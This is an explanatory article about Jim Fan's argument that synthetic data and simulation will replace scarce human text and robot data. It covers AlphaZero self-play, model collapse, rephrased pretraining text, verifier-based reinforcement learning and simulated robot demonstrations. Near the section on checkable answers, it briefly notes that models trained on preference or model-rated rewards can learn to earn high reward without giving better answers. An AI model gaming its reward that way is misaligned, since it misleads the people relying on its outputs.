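# Jim Fan on synthetic data as the next source of AI training tokens

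## The shortage of human text and Fan's claim of 2023

Synthetic data is training data that a simulator or a model produces, rather than data recorded from people or the world. The practice is old. In an early example from Interconnects' *Synthetic data*, translation researchers had a model translate real sentences, then trained a model to turn those translations back into the originals. Ambitions for synthetic data have grown considerably since about 2022, because the companies that build large language models could see that human-written text was running short.

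Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chip company NVIDIA, has argued since 2023 that synthetic data will take over when human text runs short. He co-leads the company's Generalist Embodied Agent Research (GEAR) lab, which builds AI agents for video games and physical robots. His claim has broadened over time. In 2023 it concerned text for language models, in 2024 it concerned simulated data for robots, and by 2026 he was arguing that computing power becomes data. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

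Fan's employer, NVIDIA, stands to profit if AI developers turn to synthetic data. Making the data takes computation, on top of the computation that training takes, and NVIDIA sells the graphics processors (GPUs) that do both. Fan is open about this connection. In Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab*, a podcast episode from September 2024, he said that "the more GPUs you put into the simulation pipeline", the more data comes out. Robots are a small part of the company's business. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game*, relays Wall Street Journal figures of about $10 billion a year from robots, cars and drones together, against roughly $303 billion in total revenue. NVIDIA can therefore gain from Fan's argument even if robots sell badly, provided that AI developers start computing data they would otherwise have collected. This is a reason to prefer tests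 by people outside the company where they exist, though it doesn't count against the argument itself.

### How much human text is left

A language model learns from tokens, which are usually pieces of words. The term also covers pieces of an image, a video or a robot's movement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses a rule of thumb of about 0.8 English words per token. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, all from text that people wrote for other purposes.

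Larger models need more text because extra parameters only help if there are enough examples to set them. With too little text, a big model memorises its training data and gains little from its size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computation gives the best results at around 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion tokens. The computation in a training run grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the best use of a hundred times more computation is to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Developers often go well past the 20-to-1 ratio, which Epoch AI calls overtraining, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run for customers. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of ten.

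Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised in June 2024. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for several passes through the rest. Their 80% interval for when developers will have used all of it is 2026 to 2032. The date depends heavily on how much developers overtrain. If they keep to the 20-to-1 ratio, the text lasts until about 2028. If they exceed the ratio fivefold, it lasts until 2027. If they exceed it a hundredfold, which the group thinks might be profitable under some conditions, the text would have run out in 2025.

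These dates are somewhat doubtful, since the group's first forecast was wrong. In 2022 it estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected them to run out by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages proved better for training models than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Models could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five. Most of the increase came from better use of existing text, and further gains of this kind may be possible.

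As of October 2026, the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Potter also cites Epoch AI's finding that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that trend holds, which it may well not, a dataset of, say, 40 trillion tokens would pass 300 trillion after three more doublings, in 2028.

Token counts also overstate the usable supply, because a lot of the web is junk. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, gives the example of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers removed cookie notices, placeholders and repeated passages from 6.1 terabytes of it, which left 750 gigabytes, about an eighth. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from a data company with an interest in the matter, uses the term "data wall" for the point past which dense, informative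 text becomes prohibitively scarce. Some languages are much closer to that point than others. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets.

By December 2024, people who had built the first large language models were also talking about a shortage of data. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of Fan's two mentors during his 2016 internship there, spoke of "peak data". Vedder recalls Sutskever describing web scrapes as the "fossil fuel" of training, a deposit that took decades to build up and developers burn once.

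Running out of human text wouldn't stop progress at once. Epoch AI calculates that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens and gain the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of computation before reaching a plateau. After that, it suggests, they would need synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, or methods that learn more from each token. In 2024 Epoch AI saw reliable gains from synthetic data only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding.

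### Fan's statements in 2023

Early in 2023, Fan recommended training on human data. In Imbue's *Jim Fan, NVIDIA*, an interview from March, he described learning the building game Minecraft from YouTube videos, a wiki and Reddit, and asked why an AI agent shouldn't do the same. An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random has practically no chance of finding a diamond; "exploration is intractable", as he put it. He still held something like this view in September 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that robots need internet data as well as simulation. So he was never claiming that synthetic data alone would be enough from the start.

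On 17 June, Fan turned to what happens when real data runs out and called simulation "the next gold mine", citing Infinigen, a source of synthetic 3D scenes. Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *About Infinigen* describes it as a free program, based on the graphics tool Blender, that generates scenes procedurally. This means it applies written rules with random settings, so one rule for making a tree can produce as many different trees as anyone wants. Because the program places every object itself, it can also supply the exact distance to each one, a label that is slow and expensive for people to add to photographs. The information in this kind of synthetic data comes from the geometry and physics that programmers wrote into the simulator. A year later, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the Epoch AI researchers, compared the race for human text to a "literal gold rush" in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot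 training data* (2024). Simulation is attractive because, unlike the stock of human text, it can keep producing new data.

On 6 July Fan predicted that the next generation of language models would use ideas from the past decade of game AI. His post referred to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company's upcoming Gemini model would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the abilities of large language models (quoted in _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs_). Game AI gets much of its data from self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself.

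Late in 2023, Fan quantified his claim, predicting that synthetic data would supply the next trillion high-quality tokens. He reportedly added that the difficulty would be sustaining the quality. Most synthetic text is written by one language model and used to train another. A trillion tokens is relatively easy to produce. It equals about a third of one percent of Epoch AI's estimated stock of human text. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* later priced that many tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $7.5 million, and guessed that OpenAI itself would pay at least $5 million, probably 10 to 100 times less than buying the data. Quality is harder to ensure, because text generation has no built-in check comparable to a simulator's physics or the outcome of a game.

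The same difficulty came up in November 2023 with Q*. Days after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, The Information and Reuters reported that the company had a new method called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. OpenAI published no details, so outsiders guessed how it worked, and several, including Fan, reasoned from the Go program AlphaGo. Lambert (2023), in _The Q* hypothesis_, expected it to apply the look-ahead of game AI to steps of reasoning, with a model scoring each step. He left open whether data generated this way could ever entirely replace internet-scale data. _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_, published by Understanding AI, made much the same guess and added that a language model would need an automatic way to check its answers, which was still missing, to learn by playing against itself.

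### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero made their own data

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but there are far too many possible games for any computer to go through them all.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, to predict the moves of expert human players (Silver, 2016). It then trained the network to win games against versions of itself. According to lecture slides from TTIC, the self-play network beat the one trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. DeepMind next used the stronger network to generate 30 million positions and trained a value network on them to predict the winner. Each position came from a different game, because positions from a single game look alike and share one result, so a network could memorise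 them. In matches, AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used both networks.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Experts at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. In 2023, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used that move to argue that creativity needs search. According to Legg, as quoted by Understanding AI, the move didn't come from the human games, but AlphaGo rated it "quite unlikely but plausible" and then found through search how good it was.

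A year later DeepMind dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and the rules of Go, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind also moved the search into training, where AlphaGo had used it only to play matches. The loop runs as follows:

1. The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each legal move. The other is v, a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).
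2. A search tests those moves by playing out hundreds of short continuations. Each continuation follows moves that have done well so far or that p favours, with a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position the network evaluates that position, and the search feeds the value back to every move on the path. The share of continuations that went through each first move gives an improved set of probabilities, π.
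3. The program picks a move using π and repeats the process for the other side until the game ends. The rules then decide who won, which fixes z: +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move, −1 for the loser's.
4. Every position in the game, with its π and z, becomes a training example. The network trains on these, and the next games start from the improved network.

The two outputs keep the search's computation manageable. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Flashcards* (2026), the policy output prunes the breadth of the search, so almost no computation goes to obviously bad moves, and the value output prunes its depth, so the search can stop well before the end of the game.

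Training in step 4 means reducing a single number, the loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result z and the forecast v. In the second part, π and p are lists with one entry per move. The raised T (for "transpose") means multiplying each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p and adding the products. The minus sign makes the total positive, and the result is smallest when p equals π. The full formula also has a regularisation term, c‖θ‖², where θ is the set of network parameters and c is a small constant. This term penalises large parameters, which discourages memorising.

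Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.05, but the search, after exploring the move, puts 60% of its continuations through it. The move then adds −0.6 × log 0.05, or about 1.8, to the loss. If training raises the network's probability to 0.6, the contribution drops to about 0.3. The next search can then start from that move and look further ahead. Similarly, if the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the error adds (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 to the loss, and training lowers the forecast.

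After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. Human games had given AlphaGo a head start, but AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program didn't need one. This is in slight tension with what Fan had said about Minecraft, where starting from scratch was hopeless. The difference is probably that every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players move at random, so a program can learn something from every game, while a random Minecraft player may never see a diamond.

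It isn't obvious that a system can learn anything from data it made itself. If the network imitated its own moves without search, π would equal p. The second part of the loss would already be at its minimum, and training would change the network only through chance in which moves it sampled. (Such chance changes can add up over generations, which is part of the worry about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train on earlier models' output.) Search avoids this problem by looking several turns ahead and using what each move leads to when setting π. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explained in a May 2026 lecture with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the search suggests a better action at every move, which becomes the training target. The result of the game, by comparison, is one number for a couple of hundred moves.

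The rules give that number without using the network, so training on it corrects the network even when it assigns high confidence to a wrong evaluation of a position. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so in a strict sense self-play adds no new information. But the best moves still have to be computed, and self-play turns part of that computation into training data.

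The rules seem to matter more than the search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program from scratch over five months without search, using only self-play and a store of past experience. The training still depended on who won each game, and most kinds of writing have no equivalent result.

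## Synthetic text put to the test, 2023 to 2026

### Model collapse

When a language model trains on another model's writing, nothing like the final score in Go corrects its mistakes. In May 2023, a few weeks before Fan called simulation a gold mine, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in a preprint that these mistakes would build up over generations of models. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In model collapse, as they named the effect, models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to what people wrote.

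The experiment used OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower set of text. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote the data for its successor, and so on for nine generations.

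They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

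Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on real articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, the models got only slightly worse.

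The set-up was also fairly harsh. The models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so drops unusual wording before the next model has even started training. Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse, though, as the simplest possible model shows. Take a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², draw n samples from it, and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, x̄, and the fitted variance is

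σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Because x̄ comes from the same samples, it sits a little closer to them than the true mean does, and the measured spread comes out too small. Its expected value is σ² × (n − 1)/n. Now draw n new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. After k rounds the expected variance is

σ² × ((n − 1)/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few lucky runs pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but the random errors still multiply from round to round, and Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero in that case too.

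The same arithmetic suggests that collapse is slow when samples are plentiful. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) puts the time for a normal distribution to lose its spread at roughly n rounds, where n is the number of samples per round. The time a model takes to forget a word is about proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Common English would therefore last a very long time, while a fact that appears on only three web pages could be lost much sooner.

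Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces everything before it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and after each round sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with every round. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell slightly, at every model size. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data here was synthetic.)

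The larger volume of data doesn't explain this. Models still got worse, though more slowly, on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out why for linear models, which fit a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount to the squared error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round i supplies only 1/i of the dataset and adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. When the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the error added each round shrinks only in proportion to 1/i, and the total again grows without limit. Accumulating data doesn't protect models perfectly outside these cases, since an image model trained on accumulated pictures of faces still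 got slowly worse and seemed to stop drawing glasses.

Accumulating data is much closer to what developers do than replacing it. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and developers can keep old web archives when they add new ones. The remaining worry is dilution, since new web pages mix human and machine text without labels. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a simplified statistical model to show that collapse is unavoidable on synthetic data alone, and that a mixture avoids it only while the synthetic part stays below some maximum. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies had by then found that keeping the original data keeps the error bounded. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to adding synthetic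 text, though it is a strong one to replacing human text, which Fan had never proposed.

### Rephrasing the web

For Fan's prediction to hold, synthetic text has to make models better, not just avoid causing collapse. Most of the evidence that it can do so comes from rephrasing, in which a developer asks a language model to rewrite a web page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so a fairly small model can do the rewriting. The main alternative is to give a model a topic and have it write something like a textbook chapter from what it learned in training.

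In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They generated the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures, then measured the loss on held-out human text.

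Rephrased text alone was no better for training than ordinary web pages, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale.

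Kang and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, so that they could estimate what each mixture would achieve at larger scales:

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted for each mixture. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. E was lower for every mixture than for web text alone, which counts against earlier theoretical work suggesting that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse. But the textbook-style data did show some of the damage the theory predicts, and the study covered only one generation of training. Larger models also tolerated a high synthetic share less well than smaller ones, so it's unclear how well the result applies to models hundreds of times bigger.

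The result also calls for caution because the web text in the study was unfiltered, and rewriting a messy page as clean prose removes some of the clutter that a good filter would remove. The same caveat applies to the headline figure in *BeyondWeb*, which comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Its researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 40% rephrased and 60% web text. After 23.2 billion tokens, it matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly cleaned web text, a 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens. The reduction was 2.7-fold when the comparison model trained on a mixture containing NVIDIA's rephrased data.

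DatologyAI's smaller experiments are more informative because most hold the supply of human text fixed. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| The same amount of web text, plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| 20 billion tokens of different web text | 46.2% |
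| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus summaries of it | 46.7% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus rephrased versions of it | 49.2% |
| The full BeyondWeb method | 50.4% |

Asking a model to continue writing gained 0.7 points over repeating the data, as much as fresh human text gained, although the model had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. Rephrasing gained 3.7 points without any new web pages.

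Rewritten text probably helps partly because it packs more information into each token. Its style also matters, since people mostly use language models by talking to them, but DatologyAI estimates that conversation makes up less than 2.7% of web text. Another possible explanation is that a small model is learning from a more capable one, though the evidence is somewhat against this. DatologyAI found little benefit from using models above 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting, and Kang and colleagues found that a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion.

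Rephrasing still adds less new information than the search in AlphaGo Zero, which found good moves that the network had underrated. A model that rewrites a page on the laws of motion makes the content easier to learn but doesn't test whether it is right, so any error in the page will probably remain in the rewrite.

There are also signs that the gains run out. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, introduced SynthLLM, a system that extracts concepts from web documents and recombines them into new questions with answers. Models fine-tuned on the resulting mathematics problems improved predictably with more data, then levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the trillion Fan had predicted. The researchers tested only one subject and one method and left pretraining to later work, so other subjects may well add their own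 gains.

Fan's forecast of a trillion synthetic tokens has held up in terms of quantity. The higher-quality part of the synthetic data that NVIDIA released in 2024 alone comes to 1.5 trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or gaining from it, but doesn't give the share of rephrased text in their training data. Microsoft reported that 40% of the training tokens for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages. Most of the leading developers keep such figures private, so it is hard to say how much of their progress came from synthetic pretraining data.

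### Answers that a program can check

Fan's comparison with game AI faced a more basic objection, already raised over Q*, that language has no equivalent of the rules that determine who wins a game of Go. Some subjects, though, allow an automatic check, called a verifier. For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to test whether it works.

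OpenAI put the idea into a product in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score called the reward. In a post on the day of o1's release, Fan described language models as simulators made of text, in which a system can try many strategies, and compared the process to AlphaGo's search. He also expected o1 to improve its successors, because the full record of each attempt that reaches a correct answer becomes a small training set with good and bad steps in it. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who follows AI closely, made a similar argument on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. He argued that much of o1's value would lie in the data it produced, because a developer can cut the dead ends out of a successful attempt and train the next model on the clean version.

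Both were partly guessing, because OpenAI had published little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a recipe in January 2025, with its model R1. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

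Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Fan had described the same difficulty in Minecraft. Here, pretraining on human text solves it by making the model good enough to succeed some of the time.

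DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on a US school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search but gave it up, because a language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and because the company struggled to train a network that could judge half-finished reasoning. Fan's analogy with search therefore doesn't fit R1 well. His prediction about data does, since DeepSeek trained both R1 and several smaller models on some 600,000 reasoning examples, collected by keeping the attempts with correct answers.

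R1-Zero's training differs from the kind that causes model collapse because it uses a verifier. The model writes all of the text, but something outside the model judges each attempt, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game. R1-Zero got much less feedback than AlphaGo Zero, however. AlphaGo Zero's search suggested an improved choice at every move, while R1-Zero got one score for an answer that might run to thousands of tokens. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

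When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Fan saw it as part of the same line of work. Reinforcement learning had already produced systems, such as AlphaGo, that were superhuman at a single task, and he saw o3 as extending that ability to more of the problems people care about. How far it can extend depends largely on which problems someone can build a verifier for.

Physics is a useful test because it has far fewer ready-made questions with answers than mathematics does. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes Sim2Reason, a system that generates such questions with a physics simulator. It assembles physical systems by random rules, simulates them, and turns the recorded results into questions. Some ask for a number, some ask for a formula, and others work backward from the result. The system discards stretches where the simulation becomes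 unstable and questions that can be solved by shortcuts. A language model then trains on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, without any real-world physics questions at that stage. The model improved on several sets of exam problems, including some from the International Physics Olympiad.

This is the closest match so far between Fan's idea of simulation as a gold mine and his prediction about text. Running the simulator turns its equations into examples a language model can learn from, but the method is limited to the physics that people have put into the simulator.

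Essays, legal advice and political judgement have no simulator. Developers use reinforcement learning for these tasks, but the reward comes from people's preferences or another model's ratings, and a model can learn to earn high rewards without giving better answers. Practice on checkable problems may carry over somewhat to other kinds of reasoning. The results from R1-Zero and Sim2Reason don't establish this, because the exams used to measure their progress also had definite answers.

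### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models after pretraining only) going back to GPT-3.5. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of the models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

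The flat part of the curve may be more relevant to Fan's claims than the steep part. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that log-perplexity doesn't capture the effects of those stages. If that conclusion about OpenAI's progress is right, data that models made by attempting problems contributed more to it than any synthetic text OpenAI added to pretraining.

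The acceleration since February has several possible causes. The test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in training as the kind of dull work that brings gains, and more code would help directly on a test made of code. Synthetic data may have contributed too, but the curve doesn't show whether it did, so it doesn't clearly support Fan's prediction unless OpenAI discloses what the newer models trained on.

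## Robot data multiplied in simulation, 2023 to 2025

### The limits of teleoperation

Robot developers have nothing comparable to the huge stock of human text that developers of language models started with. A robot needs many motor commands every second, and hardly anyone has had a reason to post those online. There are plenty of videos of people opening doors, but as Fan told Sequoia Capital in 2024, internet data doesn't include the actions a robot would have to take.

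Researchers usually record robot actions through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. Each attempt produces a trajectory, a sequence of what the robot observed and how it moved. *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper from Fan's group on a model for humanoid robots, describes operators wearing wrist trackers and motion-sensing gloves while software translated their movements into robot movements 20 times a second.

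Recording robot demonstrations is slow. A trained operator needs about a minute to record one good demonstration, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025). Even with operators working in shifts, a robot can record at most 24 hours a day, or 8,760 hours a year. Fan's group had 88 hours of its own humanoid recordings when it trained GR00T N1. Pooling recordings from many laboratories helps only somewhat, because differences in robots' joints, sensors and controls create what the GR00T N1 paper calls "data islands".

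A simulator avoids the time limit and logs every motor command automatically. Fan told Sequoia Capital that simulators on GPUs can run 10,000 times faster than real time.

### Eureka

A simulated robot can learn by reinforcement learning without any human demonstrations, but someone has to write the reward. This is harder than it sounds. In a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% thought the results were suboptimal. Eureka, which Fan co-supervised, hands the job to a language model:

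1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do. It writes 16 reward functions, each a short program.
2. For each reward function, a simulated robot trains a controller, the neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements. A separate task score, which GPT-4 can't change, measures how well each controller does the job.
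3. The best reward function goes back to GPT-4 with a log of how the task score and every term in the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions.
4. The loop runs for five rounds. The researchers ran it five times per task, which makes 400 reward functions for each one.

The paper gives an example in which a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first attempt was

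R = e^(−20d) + m

Here d is zero when the object is in the right orientation and grows with the error, and m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. The second term looks like a mistake, since the hand would earn more reward by moving its fingers away. After revision the reward became

R = 0.5e^(−30d) + 0.3e^(−10m) − 0.2p

The middle term is now largest when a fingertip is close to the object, and p is a penalty that applies when the object spins too fast.

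Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. When GPT-4 received only the task score, without a log of the separate reward terms, the average score on the first set fell by 28.6%. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, after first training it to turn the pen to random positions. A controller trained only on pen spinning couldn't complete a single cycle.

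GPT-4 writes a few dozen lines of code per reward. Most of the data Eureka generates consists of the robot's attempts at the task, and the simulator has the same role that the rules of Go had for AlphaGo Zero. The training algorithm uses each batch of attempts briefly and then discards it, leaving a controller for one task. This fits Fan's comparison with game AI well, but it doesn't supply tokens for a general robot model. The results were also entirely in simulation.

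### Multiplying a human demonstration

The pipeline that Fan promoted in 2024 does keep its data. It starts with one human trajectory, places the task in N different simulated scenes and varies the motion M ways in each. If a fraction s of the attempts succeed, the number of trajectories it keeps is

1 × N × M × s

The scenes come from *RoboCasa* (2024), a simulator with 120 kitchens and more than 2,500 3D objects. Its developers used image and 3D generators to make some of the surfaces and objects, and a language model to help think up tasks. The motions come from *MimicGen* (2023), which has no generative model in it. It cuts a demonstration into segments that each involve one object, such as reaching for a mug and gripping it. If the mug was in pose A during the demonstration (its position and orientation, written as a matrix) and is in pose B in the new scene, every hand pose T in that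 segment becomes

T′ = B A⁻¹ T

The hand then approaches the mug as the person's did, relative to the mug. If the mug is ten centimetres further left, the whole grasp shifts left by the same amount. The software fills in a path from the robot hand's current position to the start of the segment, plays the commands in the simulator, and goes on to the next object. At the end, it discards the attempt if the task failed.

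Many of the simulated attempts fail. *DexMimicGen* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to robots with two arms, reported success rates of 29% for flipping a cup, 44% for loading plates into a dishwasher and 76% for closing cupboards. With RoboCasa's 120 kitchens and, say, ten motions in each, one human trajectory would give 1,200 attempts. About 350 would succeed at the lowest of those rates and about 910 at the highest.

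The best evidence on the quality of generated data comes from *MimicGen*, which reports that 200 demonstrations generated from 10 human ones trained a robot about as well as 200 human demonstrations. Few of the later experiments repeat this comparison between equal numbers of generated and human demonstrations.

The method is harder to apply to two arms, which sometimes work separately, sometimes have to move together and sometimes have to wait for each other. DexMimicGen therefore gives each arm its own segments, with rules for when to synchronise them. Jiang and colleagues, again including Fan, used it to turn 60 human demonstrations into 21,000. In simulation, a controller trained on five human demonstrations of clearing up a drawer succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations. Replaying the human demonstrations with random noise also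 produced more data, but on the three tasks where the researchers tried this, controllers trained on it succeeded at most 27% of the time, compared with at least 74% with DexMimicGen.

Success rose as the number of generated demonstrations went from 100 to 1,000, but didn't always rise further at 5,000. This is probably because they were all generated from the same five or ten human motions. The method varies the positions of objects much more than how they are handled.

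Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on a physical humanoid that had to sort cans. A controller trained on four human demonstrations never succeeded, while one trained on 40 generated demonstrations succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The experiment only partly tests simulated data, because the researchers used the simulator to plan and check each motion, but the physical robot then carried it out and the controller learned from real camera footage. They also didn't compare the result with 40 human demonstrations, so the experiment mostly shows that 40 demonstrations work better than four.

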